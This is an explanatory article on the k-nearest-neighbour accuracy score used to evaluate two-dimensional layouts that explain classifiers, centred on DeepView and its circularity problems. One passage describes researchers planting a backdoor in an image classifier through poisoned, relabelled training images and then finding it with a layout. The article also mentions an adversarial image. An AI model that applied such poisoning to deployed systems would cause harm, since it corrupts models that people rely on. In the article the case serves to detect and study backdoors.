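# k-nearest-neighbour accuracy as a test of explanations: comparing a low-dimensional layout with a classifier's labels

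## Explaining a classifier with a two-dimensional layout of its data

The k-nearest-neighbour accuracy, Q_kNN, is a score for pictures that researchers draw to explain a machine-learning classifier. Each input to the classifier, such as a photograph, becomes a dot on a plane, and the arrangement of the dots (the layout) should show which inputs the classifier treats alike. Q_kNN is the share of dots whose classifier-assigned label matches the label of most of their nearest dots. A high score means that inputs with the same assigned label mostly lie together. It is less clear whether a high score also means that the layout explains the classifier, and judging that requires knowing how people make these layouts.

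### Classifiers and their labels

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea (2019), in *Image-Based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries*, write it as f: D → C, where D is the space of possible inputs and C is the set of class labels. Training fits f to a set of examples, but the trained function assigns a label to every input in D, including those in large regions with no collected examples. Decision boundaries are the places where the label changes, and they divide D into regions in which every input gets the same label.

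If an input consists of n numbers, D has n dimensions. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D has 3,072 dimensions, too many for anyone to look at a decision boundary directly.

Most neural-network classifiers return a probability for every class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network gives one image a probability of 0.95 for "ship", and gives another 0.40 for "ship" and 0.38 for "car". Both images get the label "ship", but a small change to the second could well change its label to "car". Some of the pictures discussed below use the probabilities as well as the labels.

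The predicted label of an input is the class that the model assigns to it, and the true label is the class that the dataset records for it. The 20-layer network in *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) classifies 91.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the two labels differ for about 830 of them. A picture of a classifier can use either set of labels. *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers* (Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer, 2015) explains that true labels show where the task itself is easy or hard, while predicted labels show which differences between inputs affect the classifier's answer and which inputs it treats as practically identical. The choice matters most for inaccurate models, which people also have the most reason to inspect.

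### Why a view of the whole model

Many methods for explaining classifiers explain one decision at a time. A saliency map marks the pixels that counted most towards an image's label. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would have changed its label. In *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) call explanations of single inputs local and contrast them with global explanations, which deal with the model's behaviour more broadly.

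A local explanation may be what a rejected loan applicant needs, but it won't show an engineer whether the same mistake occurs in a thousand other cases. Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer point out that the overall error rate doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly over the input space or concentrated in one region, or whether they are unavoidable because the classes overlap. They list questions that one could answer with a picture of the whole classifier. Does a class fall into several separate groups, and how does the classifier handle them? What happens to outliers? How do the boundaries run where classes overlap, and are they so convoluted that the model has probably overfitted? For classifiers built around prototypical examples, one can also ask where those examples lie in relation to the data.

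Schulz, Hinder and Hammer describe a serious problem that the error rate would not have revealed. They planted a backdoor in a network that classifies the clothing images of the Fashion-MNIST dataset. To do this, they added a small pattern to some training images of one class and changed the labels of those images to another class. The trained network still scored 90% on clean test images. They then drew a layout of 600 test images, 20 of which carried the pattern, and saw that trousers and bags were unexpectedly close together. When they looked more closely at that area, they found that the network had classified bags with a mark in the top right corner as trousers. People hope to make this sort of discovery with such a layout, though it is harder when nobody suspects a backdoor, and here they already knew it was there.

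### What two dimensions lose

A classifier is easy to draw when its inputs have only two dimensions. As in textbooks, one runs the classifier at every position on the plane, colours each position by the predicted label, and plots the data on top. Inputs with more dimensions first need dimensionality reduction, also called projection, which gives each input a position in two dimensions.

The two dominant techniques in this literature are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). t-SNE converts the distances between inputs into probabilities that one input is a neighbour of another, does the same for the dots on the plane, and moves the dots to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities. UMAP similarly estimates the probability that an edge connects each pair of inputs, given their distance and how crowded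 their surroundings are, and looks for dot positions that yield similar edge probabilities. Both methods mainly try to keep neighbours together. Kim, Telea and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction*, warn that the exact distances between dots in such layouts mean little. With t-SNE, even the arrangement of the dots can change from run to run, because the optimisation can reach different solutions.

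Schulz, Brinkrolf and Hammer (2017) state in *Efficient Kernelization of Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction* that projecting data to the plane loses information and becomes an ill-posed problem when the intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the data really vary, exceeds two. Ill-posed means that the data alone don't determine which layout is right. For example, flattening a solid three-dimensional ball must either separate points that were close or put points together that were far apart. In general, many different inputs can land on the same spot.

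Hamilton and Teasdale (2008), in *Visualizing and clustering high throughput sub-cellular localization imaging*, measured how much nearest-neighbour accuracy drops when data is projected to fewer dimensions. They used 502 microscope images of cells, divided into ten classes by the part of the cell shown, with 50 statistics describing each image. They classified each image by a vote of its three nearest neighbours. The vote was right for 94.0% of the images when distances were computed from the original statistics, 83.2% after projection to three dimensions, and 68.9% after projection to two. The loss in two dimensions varied widely by class, with accuracy staying at 97.9% for the Golgi apparatus but falling to 38.5% for mitochondria. The projection method was Sammon mapping, an older technique that tries to preserve distances. t-SNE usually separates groups better, so these figures don't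 estimate what a modern layout loses, but they show that a layout can badly mix up classes that were easy to tell apart in the original data.

A two-dimensional layout has to lose some of the structure in the data, so it is useful to choose what is lost. An ordinary projection is meant to preserve all the structure, and for photographs that may mean keeping differences in brightness at the expense of differences in what the photographs show. A discriminative projection uses class information to determine which differences to prioritise.

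### The four steps of DeepView

DeepView is a method of this discriminative kind, and the paper that introduced it gave Q_kNN its name and present form. It appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. DeepView aims to recover the textbook picture, with data points on a coloured background, for a deep network.

The coloured background is the hard part to draw. A plain scatter plot has gaps between the dots, and Rodrigues and colleagues note that the viewer can only guess where the boundary runs through a gap. Filling the gaps requires running the classifier on inputs between the data points, but the number of positions in the input space grows exponentially with its dimensions. With just ten values per dimension, CIFAR-10 would need 10^3072 positions. Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer avoided this problem in 2015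 by choosing positions on the plane and working backwards to inputs. DeepView also does this, in four steps.

1. Project the data. A variant of UMAP gives each input x_i a position y_i = π(x_i) on the plane. In place of the ordinary distance between two inputs it uses a discriminative distance, which grows when the model's output changes on the way from one to the other.
2. Lay a fine, regular grid over the layout and map every grid position r_i back to an artificial input s_i = π⁻¹(r_i). No exact inverse exists, because the projection merges inputs, so the method computes a weighted average of reference inputs fitted to the data. References whose dots lie near the grid position weigh most. For photographs the result is a blended image.
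3. Run the network on the artificial inputs and record its class probabilities.
4. Colour each grid position by the predicted label of its artificial input. The intensity of the colour expresses how certain the network is, which the method measures by the entropy of the probabilities (low when one class has nearly all of the probability). The data points go on top.

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer applied this to 300 CIFAR-10 test images and added one adversarial example, an image they had altered to fool the network. It showed a ship, and it sat in a small pocket of "car" colour inside the "ship" region. They used the inverse projection to produce images from positions around it. The images from inside the pocket still looked like ships to a human, but the network classified them as cars.

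Any such reading assumes that the picture is accurate, so the authors ask whether the layout shows the classifier's view of the data and whether the background shows the classifier's decisions.

Their test of the background is to send each data point through the loop. They take its dot, map the dot back to an artificial input, and check whether the network gives the artificial input the same label as the original. On CIFAR-10 the labels agreed for 99.5% of the points that had helped to fit the inverse projection and for 83.3% of points that had not. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. So the background is very reliable right at the dots that shaped it and noticeably less so elsewhere, which is awkward, because the areas between the dots were the reason for drawing a background at all. (The CIFAR-10 figure for unseen points rests on few images: a 30% share of 300 is only 90.)

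Q_kNN tests the layout on the assumption that, if the projection takes the classifier's decisions properly into account, points close to each other should be points that the classifier labels alike. It uses the k-nearest-neighbour rule, a simple classifier that gives a point the most common label among the k nearest points whose labels are known. In a typical example with k = 5 from *Evaluation of Improvements in the Separation of Monolayer and Multilayer Films*, three of the five neighbours are multilayer films and two are monolayer, so the new point gets the label "multilayer". Q_kNN applies this rule to the dots in the layout, again with k = 5, using the network's predicted labels, and measures how often the neighbours' most common label matches the point's own. For the CIFAR-10 images, the layout from ordinary UMAP scored 18.3% and DeepView's layout 96.3%, though DeepView had already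 used the network's outputs to place the points.

### Where the score came from

Very little of this was new in 2019. In 2008, Hamilton and Teasdale called nearest-neighbour classification "a common technique" for testing projections. *Probabilistic Dimensionality Reduction via Structure Learning* (2016) uses it with a single neighbour to compare nine methods on ten datasets. Kim and colleagues use a similar measure, the neighbourhood hit, which averages the share of each point's k neighbours that have the same label as the point, instead of taking a vote. If three of a point's five neighbours match, the point counts as 0.6 rather than as a full success.

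All of these use true labels, so the score measures how well the projection keeps points of the same class together, and there is no classifier to explain. *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation* (2025) continues this practice. It divides the k-nearest-neighbour accuracy in the layout by the accuracy in the original data and reports the logarithm of the ratio. A value of zero means that the projection did not change the accuracy, however hard the classes were to separate in the original data.

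DeepView used the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer had taken a step in this direction by comparing each point's predicted label with the label that the background showed at its position. In one of their examples, the agreement was 42% for a simple linear projection, which made three clusters overlap, and 99% for t-SNE, which kept them apart. Their score tests the background, whereas Q_kNN needs only the points and their predicted labels.

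Using the network's labels instead of the true ones changes what counts as an error. If the network classifies a photograph of a ship as a car, a score based on true labels is higher when the photograph's dot lies among ships, while Q_kNN is higher when the dot lies among the other images that the network classifies as cars. Q_kNN is more suitable for someone who wants to understand the network, because the layout should show the network's mistakes too.

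Q_kNN is a limited measure of how good an explanation is. Roberts and colleagues, who applied DeepView to the language model BERT, use it to gauge the layout's "fidelity to the model's decision function", which is a stronger description than "neighbours tend to share a predicted label". Definitions of faithfulness vary, but a workable one is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its outputs. Q_kNN is calculated from the positions of the dots and the model's predicted labels, so how the model arrived at those labels can affect the score only through the labels themselves and whatever the projection built into the layout.

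## How the score is computed

Computing Q_kNN requires the position y_i of each dot in the layout, the predicted label c_i = f(x_i) of the input that the dot represents, and a neighbourhood size k. The computation uses the original inputs only to obtain the labels. For a layout of n dots, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take one dot, i, and measure its straight-line distance to every other dot.
2. Keep the k dots with the smallest distances. They form the neighbourhood N_k(i), which never contains dot i itself.
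3. Count the predicted labels in N_k(i) and call the most common one v_i. If several labels share first place, a tie rule picks one of them.
4. Count dot i as a success if v_i = c_i.
5. Do the same for all n dots and divide the number of successes by n.

In symbols, with # for the number of members of a set:

Q_kNN = #{ i : v_i = c_i } / n

Schulz and colleagues use a k of 5, which they call a standard choice, though other values can give different scores. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so rotating or enlarging the whole layout does not change it. Stretching a single axis can change the score, because different dots may then be nearest. A plot with unequal axis scales can therefore show different neighbourhoods from those used to compute the score.

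The score ignores the original inputs, whereas many quality measures for projections compare each point's neighbours before and after the projection. Kim and colleagues, for example, use one measure that penalises false neighbours (close in the layout but not in the data) and another that penalises missing neighbours (close in the data but not in the layout). Roberts and colleagues explain that such measures don't suit DeepView because they rely on an ordinary distance between inputs. A discriminative projection is designed to override that distance, so these measures would penalise the changes it is meant to make.

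The papers report the result differently. Schulz and colleagues define Q_kNN as the leave-one-out *error* of a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the numbers they give under that name are accuracies, so their 96.3% is a good score. Roberts and colleagues repeat the definition and do report errors, so an entry of 0.004 in their tables means an accuracy of 99.6%. Comparing the two papers requires converting one set of numbers by subtracting each from 1.

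Ties can't occur with two classes and an odd k, but with k = 5 and three or more classes, the votes can split two, two and one. If a dot labelled "ship" has two ships, two cars and a truck around it, the tie rule alone decides whether it counts as a success. Schulz and colleagues state no rule. The tie could go to the label of the nearest tied neighbour, to a tied label chosen at random, or to whichever tied class comes first in the list. The last option is easy to program but favours the same classes every time. It is probably best to compute the score twice, counting all ties that involve the dot's own label first as successes and then as failures. If the two results are far apart, many dots lie where several classes meet, which is also useful to know when reading the picture.

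### A worked example

Suppose a one-dimensional layout places eight points at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.3. The classifier labels the first three A and the other five B, and k is 3.

| Position | Predicted label | Labels of the three nearest points | Majority | Success? | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A, A, B | A | yes | 2/3 |
| 1 | A | A, A, B | A | yes | 2/3 |
| 2.1 | A | A, B, A | A | yes | 2/3 |
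| 3.3 | B | A, A, A | A | no | 0 |
| 10 | B | B, B, B | B | yes | 1 |
| 11 | B | B, B, B | B | yes | 1 |
| 12.1 | B | B, B, B | B | yes | 1 |
| 13.3 | B | B, B, B | B | yes | 1 |

Seven of the eight points are successes, so Q_kNN is 7/8, or 87.5%. The point at 3.3 fails because it is labelled B but lies among points labelled A. It also gives each of its three neighbours one wrong vote, but each has two right votes and so still counts as a success.

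### Neighbourhood hit and other variants

The last column of the table leads to the neighbourhood hit, which averages the matching shares without taking a vote:

neighbourhood hit = (1/n) · Σ_i #{ j in N_k(i) : c_j = c_i } / k

The eight shares add up to 6, so the neighbourhood hit is 6/8, or 75%. The formula works equally well with true labels.

The vote discards the size of the majority. In a two-class layout where every dot has three matching neighbours out of five, Q_kNN is 100% and the neighbourhood hit is 60%. The vote can also exaggerate small changes. If the classifier in the worked example also labelled the point at 2.1 as B, the left group would hold two As and two Bs, and the vote would go against all four of its points. That single label would lower Q_kNN from 7/8 to 4/8, but the neighbourhood hit only from 75% to 67%. The neighbourhood hit is therefore steadier for layouts with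 mixed regions, and reporting both scores takes no extra work.

*A Kernel Measure of Dissimilarity between M Distributions* (2022) considers a classifier that copies the label of one neighbour chosen at random from the k nearest. For each point, the chance that it copies the right label is the share of neighbours with that label, so its expected accuracy over all points equals the neighbourhood hit. Q_kNN is the accuracy of a classifier that instead uses the majority label among all k neighbours.

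When both scores use the same neighbours, the neighbourhood hit can't exceed (1 + Q_kNN)/2, because at most half of a dot's neighbours can have its label if the vote gives it a different one. This limit can be used to check published numbers. *MAPLE* (Huang, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) presents a new projection method and reports both measures, with true labels, on eight datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, its layout has a neighbourhood hit of 0.761 and a higher nearest-neighbour accuracy of 0.818, as expected if the vote overrides a minority of mismatched neighbours. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the accuracy is 0.813, which would limit the neighbourhood hit to 0.907, but the reported hit is 0.922. The two figures must therefore come from different neighbourhood sizes or differ in some other setting, so one can't draw conclusions from the gap between them.

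Huang and colleagues also mention the objection that all label-based scores face, that classes don't always form clusters in the original data. They consider their own datasets safe because the classes are well defined. The objection is stronger for predicted labels, since a classifier can draw a boundary through a continuous cloud of inputs. A layout that separates the two halves would then score better than one that shows the cloud as it is.

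*Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation* uses the log of the ratio of layout accuracy to accuracy in the original data. For Hamilton and Teasdale's cell images in two dimensions, this would be −0.31, using the natural log. With predicted labels, a positive value would mean that the layout groups inputs by the classifier's answers better than the distances between the original inputs do. Discriminative projections are designed to achieve this, unlike ordinary ones.

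### Predicted labels and true labels

Suppose the true label of the point at 3.3 is A, but the classifier predicted B. With true labels, the left group has four As and the right group has four Bs, so the score is 8/8 and doesn't reflect the classifier's mistake. With predicted labels, the score is 7/8 because the layout places an input classified as B among inputs classified as A.

Conversely, if the layout placed the misclassified point at 8.8, next to the right-hand group, the score would be 8/8 with predicted labels and 7/8 with true labels. Tuning the projection to raise the true-label score would therefore produce the worse picture of this classifier.

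For an accurate network the two scores will usually be close, so the distinction is easy to overlook. At its overall error rate, the CIFAR-10 network in the DeepView paper would misclassify only about 25 images in a sample of 300. Counting how many of those 25 lie among images with their predicted label, and how many among images with their true label, would be a more informative test of where a layout places misclassified images.

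The colours in the plots can add to the confusion. Schulz and colleagues colour each dot by its true label and add a cross in a second colour where the network's prediction differs. Roberts and colleagues also colour the dots by true label. A viewer who checks whether the dots form patches of one colour is therefore estimating the true-label score, while the number in the text uses predicted labels. A dot that looks out of place may still raise Q_kNN, because its neighbours can share its predicted label.

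### What leaving one out does

Q_kNN excludes each dot from its own neighbourhood because the dot would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With k = 1, every dot would then be compared with its own label, and every layout would score 100%. With larger k, including the dot would still inflate the score, but by less. If the dots in the worked example counted among their own three neighbours, the neighbourhood hit would rise from 6/8 to 7/8.

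Software defaults can differ from the settings used in papers. Van Assel's *Source code for torchdr.eval.knn_labels*, part of a dimensionality reduction library, excludes each point from its own neighbours by default but sets k to 10, so matching the DeepView figures requires changing k.

For some measures, one can count a point among its own neighbours and correct for it afterwards. Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, shows this for predicting a number by averaging the values of the k nearest points. Under a condition on how one breaks ties, the leave-one-out mean squared error equals the mean squared error of the (k+1)-neighbour average on the training data, multiplied by (k+1)²/k². The correction works because the point's own value always makes up 1/(k+1) of the average. The neighbourhood hit allows a similar correction, because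 a point's own label always adds exactly one match. If h is the average share of matching labels among k+1 neighbours including the point itself, the share without it is ((k+1)h − 1)/k. A majority vote has no such formula, because one extra vote changes the outcome for some points and not for others, so for Q_kNN the program has to drop the point before counting.

In machine learning, leave-one-out normally means removing an example, fitting the whole model again without it, and testing the new model on that example. A nearest-neighbour classifier has nothing to fit, so leaving an example out only requires removing its vote. The layout, however, was fitted with every dot included. t-SNE and UMAP move all the dots together, so each dot and its neighbours influenced one another's positions.

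*Hierarchical Subspace Learning for Dimensionality Reduction to Improve Classification Accuracy* (2021) describes the usual test, in which the points of a training set vote on the label of a sample from a separate testing set. To test a layout this way, one would fit it to some of the inputs, place new inputs on it without moving the old dots, and then take the vote. Q_kNN does not place new inputs on the layout, so a score of 96% does not mean that a new photograph would land among photographs with the same predicted label 96% of the time. This is not a problem if the score is only supposed to describe the picture at hand, but it matters when someone uses the score as evidence about how the classifier treats other inputs.

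### Two scores for the background

Q_kNN concerns the dots and would be the same if the coloured background were random. To test the background, Schulz and colleagues send each dot back through the inverse projection and check whether

f(π⁻¹(y_i)) = f(x_i).

Q_data is the share of agreement among the points used to fit the inverse projection (99.5% for CIFAR-10), and Q_¬data is the share among the 30% of points held out from that fit (83.3%).

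An earlier draft of the paper, from September 2019, includes a harder case that uses 300 ImageNet photographs of acoustic guitars, electric guitars and grand pianos, and the network AlexNet, which distinguishes 1,000 classes. Q_data is 90.7% and Q_¬data is 54.4%, so nearly half of the held-out photographs had the wrong colour behind them in the layout.

Q_data is high partly by construction, because at each fitted dot's position, that dot's own reference input has the largest weight in the blend. A parameter, a, controls how fast the weights fall with distance. If a were very large, the inverse would return each fitted input unchanged at its own dot, and Q_data would be 100% for any layout in which no two dots coincide, even a random one. Schulz and colleagues choose the smallest a that doesn't cause a large drop in Q_data. This is sensible because a smaller a gives a smoother blend, but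 it means they used Q_data both to set up the method and to judge it. Q_¬data is therefore more informative than Q_data.

Schulz and colleagues describe Q_¬data as a rating of "areas without data", but this slightly overstates what it measures. The held-out points already had places in the layout, in areas where photographs tend to land. A wide gap between clusters has no photographs to test, and because the references are further away, the colour there may well be less reliable than Q_¬data suggests.

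More test points wouldn't show whether the colour in a gap is correct, because there is no original input there and so no correct label to compare it with. Many different inputs could project to the same spot, and the network might label them differently. The background shows the network's label for only one of them, a blend that may not resemble any real photograph. It would be reasonable to trust the colour close to the dots, and to look at the artificial image before drawing any conclusion from an island or a winding boundary in an empty area.

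Roberts and colleagues draw a larger circle around each dot whose predicted label differs from the background, which shows where the disagreements are as well as how many there are. They define Q_data as the agreement between predicted labels and the background, but list it as an error. They don't say whether the points were used to fit the inverse. Their values come in steps of about 0.013, or 1/75, which suggests that they used 75 sentences, or 30% of their sample of 250. If those were held-out sentences, their Q_data corresponds to what Schulz and colleagues call Q_¬data.

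### Sampling error

All these scores come from small samples. If we treat the n points as independent trials with success rate p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the CIFAR-10 layout, with p = 0.963 and n = 300, this is 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 94% to 98%. The September 2019 draft gives 97.0% for the same network and sample size, a difference of two photographs, which is well within sampling error.

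Q_¬data is much less certain because it uses only the held-out points. The CIFAR-10 figure is 75 successes out of 90, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 90%. The drop from 99.5% is far too large to be sampling error. For Fashion-MNIST, the drop from 98.6% to 95.0% is 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of about 3.4 points, so the background may be nearly as good at held-out points as at fitted ones.

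With 250 points, as in the BERT paper, each point changes the score by 0.4 percentage points. Roberts and colleagues list errors for six settings of DeepView's mixing weight, which determines how much ordinary distance counts in the layout. For one fine-tuned model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, the errors are 0.008, 0.020, 0.008, 0.020, 0.016 and 0.036, or 2, 5, 2, 5, 4 and 9 sentences. The differences among the first five are too small to show a pattern. Their summary table also gives figures such as "2 ± 2", where the second number is the standard deviation across datasets, not the uncertainty of any one score.

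The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because the points aren't independent. Each point's label counts in the vote for several others, and in the worked example one changed label turned three successes into failures. The formula doesn't include the variation between runs of t-SNE or UMAP on the same data either. To measure both effects, one would draw several samples, build several layouts from each, and report the spread.

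Two layouts of the same points are better compared point by point than by their intervals. The comparison counts the points that succeed in only one layout and tests whether they favour one layout more than coin tosses would. If one layout has two errors and the other has the same two plus three more, all three differences favour the first layout. Three coin tosses would all land the same way one time in four.

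## When the layout is built from the classifier's own outputs

The gap between 18.3% for ordinary UMAP and 96.3% for DeepView on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be sampling error, but it is less impressive than it looks because some of the agreement is built in. DeepView uses the network's outputs to place images close together, and Q_kNN then measures whether nearby images got the same label from that network. How much of the agreement is built in depends on the distance that DeepView passes to UMAP, especially the mixing weight λ.

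### The discriminative distance

To compare two inputs x and y, DeepView takes the straight line between them in the input space and divides it into T equal steps, with points p_0 = x, p_1, and so on up to p_T = y. Roberts and colleagues write the distance as

d(x, y) = Σ_{i=1}^{T} [ (1 − λ) · d_JS(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ · d_S(p_{i−1}, p_i) ]

Here f(p) is the full list of class probabilities that the model returns for p, whereas earlier it was only the label. The distance d_S does not depend on the classifier. For images, it is the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

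The term d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. If the lists are p and q, and m is their average, then

d_JS(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ_c p_c · ln(p_c / m_c).

The distance is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. It reaches its maximum, √(ln 2) or about 0.83, when one point is certainly a ship and the other is certainly a car. If one point has probabilities of 51% for ship and 49% for car, and the other has the reverse, the distance is only 0.014, although the predicted labels differ. The distance therefore puts confident predictions of different classes far apart but leaves uncertain inputs on either side of a boundary close together. Those uncertain inputs are the most likely to lower Q_kNN in a discriminative layout.

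Schulz and colleagues add up the changes in the classifier's output along the line from x to y. Comparing only f(x) with f(y) would put any two inputs with the same outputs at distance zero, even with a region of another class between them. Suppose a network is certain that x and y are both ships, but the line between them runs through a region where it is certain of "car". Comparing the end points gives 0. Adding up the changes along the line gives at least 1.67 (0.83 entering the car region and 0.83 leaving it), as long as one of the points p_i falls inside that region. The layout can therefore show that a class consists of separate groups.

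Strictly, the path should be the shortest one under this distance, and it may be curved. DeepView uses a straight line because the shortest path is hard to find, and Schulz and colleagues cite earlier work that found this approximation sensible. The straight line can still overestimate the distance. If the ship region is shaped like a horseshoe, a straight line between its ends leaves the region and comes back, while a path around the bend stays inside it. For photographs, the points on the line are blends of two pictures, so the distance depends partly on how the network classifies images unlike any it trained on.

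The path also takes a lot of computation. A layout of 300 images has 44,850 pairs, and ten steps per pair require about 400,000 extra runs of the network. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would require about 450 million, which helps explain why the published scores come from a few hundred points.

### What the mixing weight does

At λ = 1, the Jensen-Shannon term disappears and DeepView's projection is UMAP with an ordinary distance. At λ = 0, the distance depends only on changes in the model's output, so two inputs joined by a line along which the output is constant are at distance zero, however different they look.

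Between these extremes, the ordinary distance's influence on the layout depends on the scales of the two terms as well as on λ. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart in Euclidean distance, while one complete change of class adds roughly 1 to the other term. Unless the program rescales the terms, the pixel distance dominates even when λ is small.

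Roberts and colleagues use cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for d_S. Unlike Euclidean distances, the cosine distances between successive points on a straight line don't add up to the distance between its ends. For two vectors of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.5, while ten steps along the line between them add up to only about 0.055. If a program follows the formula literally, taking more steps therefore reduces the weight of the ordinary distance even when λ stays the same, so the same value of λ in two papers may describe quite different mixtures.

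### CIFAR-10 with and without the outputs

On CIFAR-10, ordinary UMAP used only pixel distances, and its k-nearest-neighbour accuracy of 18.3% means that the layout would be nearly useless for studying the network's decisions. Accuracy was 96.3% when the distance included the network's outputs, which shows that UMAP can preserve them in a two-dimensional layout.

That shows UMAP could fit the distances into two dimensions, which was not guaranteed. But only one of the methods had access to the network, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of how well the methods discover the way the network groups images. The comparison also can't show that the pixels contain the grouping, or that the network's internal processing has the shape of the layout.

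For AlexNet and the photographs of guitars and pianos, using the outputs again raised the score, from 39.5% to 79.1%. About one photograph in five still lay among photographs with a different predicted label, so circular construction doesn't guarantee a score near 100%. Schulz and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the greater complexity of the data and the classifier.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

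The BERT experiments vary λ, so they show more clearly what the outputs contribute. Roberts and colleagues used seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tasks phrased as classification, and drew 250 examples per task from outside the classifier's training data. BERT's encoder turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small network called the classification head turns the embedding into class probabilities. DeepView here treats the embedding as the input, so the ordinary distance is the cosine distance between embeddings.

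They compared three kinds of classifier. With a frozen encoder, they trained only the head. With a fine-tuned encoder, they trained encoder and head together on one task. The multi-task version has one encoder, trained on all the tasks at once, with a separate head for each. The mean Q_kNN errors, in percent, were:

| Encoder | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
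| Frozen | 27 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The frozen averages leave out tasks on which the classifier did no better than random. The 27% matches the mean over four tasks. The mean over all seven would be 16%, because a low error is easy to get when a classifier gives nearly every input the same label.

The most informative entry is the 2% for fine-tuned encoders at λ = 1. At that setting the distance doesn't use the classification head, so the projection had no predicted labels or probabilities. About 98% of the points still lay among neighbours with the same predicted label. That agreement must come from the embedding, because the fine-tuned encoder puts texts with the same label near each other before the head computes any probabilities.

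The finding is modest because fine-tuning optimises for something close to it. The head of a fine-tuned model is a single linear layer, which can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so training pushes the encoder to arrange the embeddings so that such boundaries can separate them by class. Still, the result wasn't guaranteed, and the frozen encoders gave a different one. Their heads classified better than random on the tasks included in the average, so the embeddings contained relevant information, but that information didn't determine which embeddings were close in cosine distance. Roberts and colleagues also conclude that the frozen embedding contains the information without being tailored to the task.

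The 27% may arise because neighbours already disagree in the embedding, or because they agree there and UMAP mixes them when it flattens the data. Computing the log ratio from *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation* with predicted labels at λ = 1 could distinguish these explanations. A ratio near zero would indicate that the disagreement is already present in the embedding.

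At λ = 0.8 and below, layouts from frozen and fine-tuned encoders get nearly the same score, even though the frozen encoders gave less accurate classifiers on all seven tasks and their embeddings are organised very differently. A researcher who saw only the scores at λ = 0.8 would miss the main difference between these models.

A similar problem may affect another comparison in the paper. For a film-review task, Roberts and colleagues counted how many local neighbours the layouts of two models had in common. At λ = 1, the frozen model's layout shared almost none with those of the fine-tuned and multi-task models. At λ = 0.8 it shared more, which they take to confirm that the frozen model's representation is now more like the multi-task model's. A simpler explanation is that both layouts now sort the reviews by predicted label. With accuracies of 80% and 91% on a two-class task, the two classifiers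 must agree on at least 71% of the test reviews, and sorting by mostly the same labels would by itself produce some shared neighbours.

### Tuning and grading with one score

Schulz and colleagues chose λ by computing Q_kNN for different values and taking the largest λ that did not significantly lower the score, which was 0.65 in the published paper. Roberts and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose 0.8 for frozen encoders and 1 for fine-tuned ones.

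This is a sensible way to choose λ. It keeps as much of the ordinary distance as possible, and because it doesn't search for the highest score, it causes little of the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many attempts. But it is a problem when the results also use the score as evidence that the layout is good. If λ = 0.65 had given 60%, the rule would have led to a smaller λ and a higher score, so the published 96.3% partly reflects the standard used to choose λ.

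Choosing λ on one sample of images and reporting the score on another would remove any inflation from the selection, but not the circularity, because the network's outputs would also enter the second layout. Roberts and colleagues report the score over the whole range of λ, which is more useful. The largest λ at which the score stays high indicates how far the ordinary distance already agrees with the classifier. For frozen encoders, the score stays high until λ is somewhere between 0.8 and 1, and for fine-tuned encoders it stays high over the whole range.

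Other work on layouts also uses the same labels to choose a setting and to compare methods. In *LambdaLens*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study SG-t-SNE-Π, a method for drawing graphs. Its λ, which is unrelated to DeepView's, controls how evenly each node's attraction spreads over its neighbours. For three citation graphs, whose nodes are documents with known topics, they tried four values of λ and kept the one with the best label-based score. They then compared the method with four others at fixed settings, using the same labels and one component of the same score. SG-t-SNE-Π came first on two of the three graphs.

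On one of these, Cora, the tuned method led by 0.932 to 0.915, a margin of 0.017. Raising λ from 1 to the chosen value of 20 had improved the combined score by 0.044. These are different scores, so the two figures can't be directly compared, but the tuning may well account for the lead. On another graph, Citeseer, the tuned method clearly lost, by 0.754 to 0.855, so a method tuned with labels can still fail. DeepView's layout gets more help than this, because the classifier's outputs are used in the distance as well as in the choice of λ.

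### A layout made from labels alone

In an extreme case, a layout can reach a Q_kNN of 100% while using nothing about the images except their predicted labels. Suppose a layout of 300 images puts all the ships in one tight cluster, all the cars in another far away, and so on, with the dots inside each cluster in random order. With k = 5, a cluster needs only four dots for each dot in it to have three neighbours with its own label, which is a majority.

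This works for any classifier, including one that assigns labels at random. The picture shows the size of each class and the label of each dot, which a two-column list would show better. Nobody could use it to find a photograph that the network nearly misclassified, or to see whether the ships form two groups. If a class has 30 images, there are about 10^32 ways to assign them to the positions in their cluster, all with the same score.

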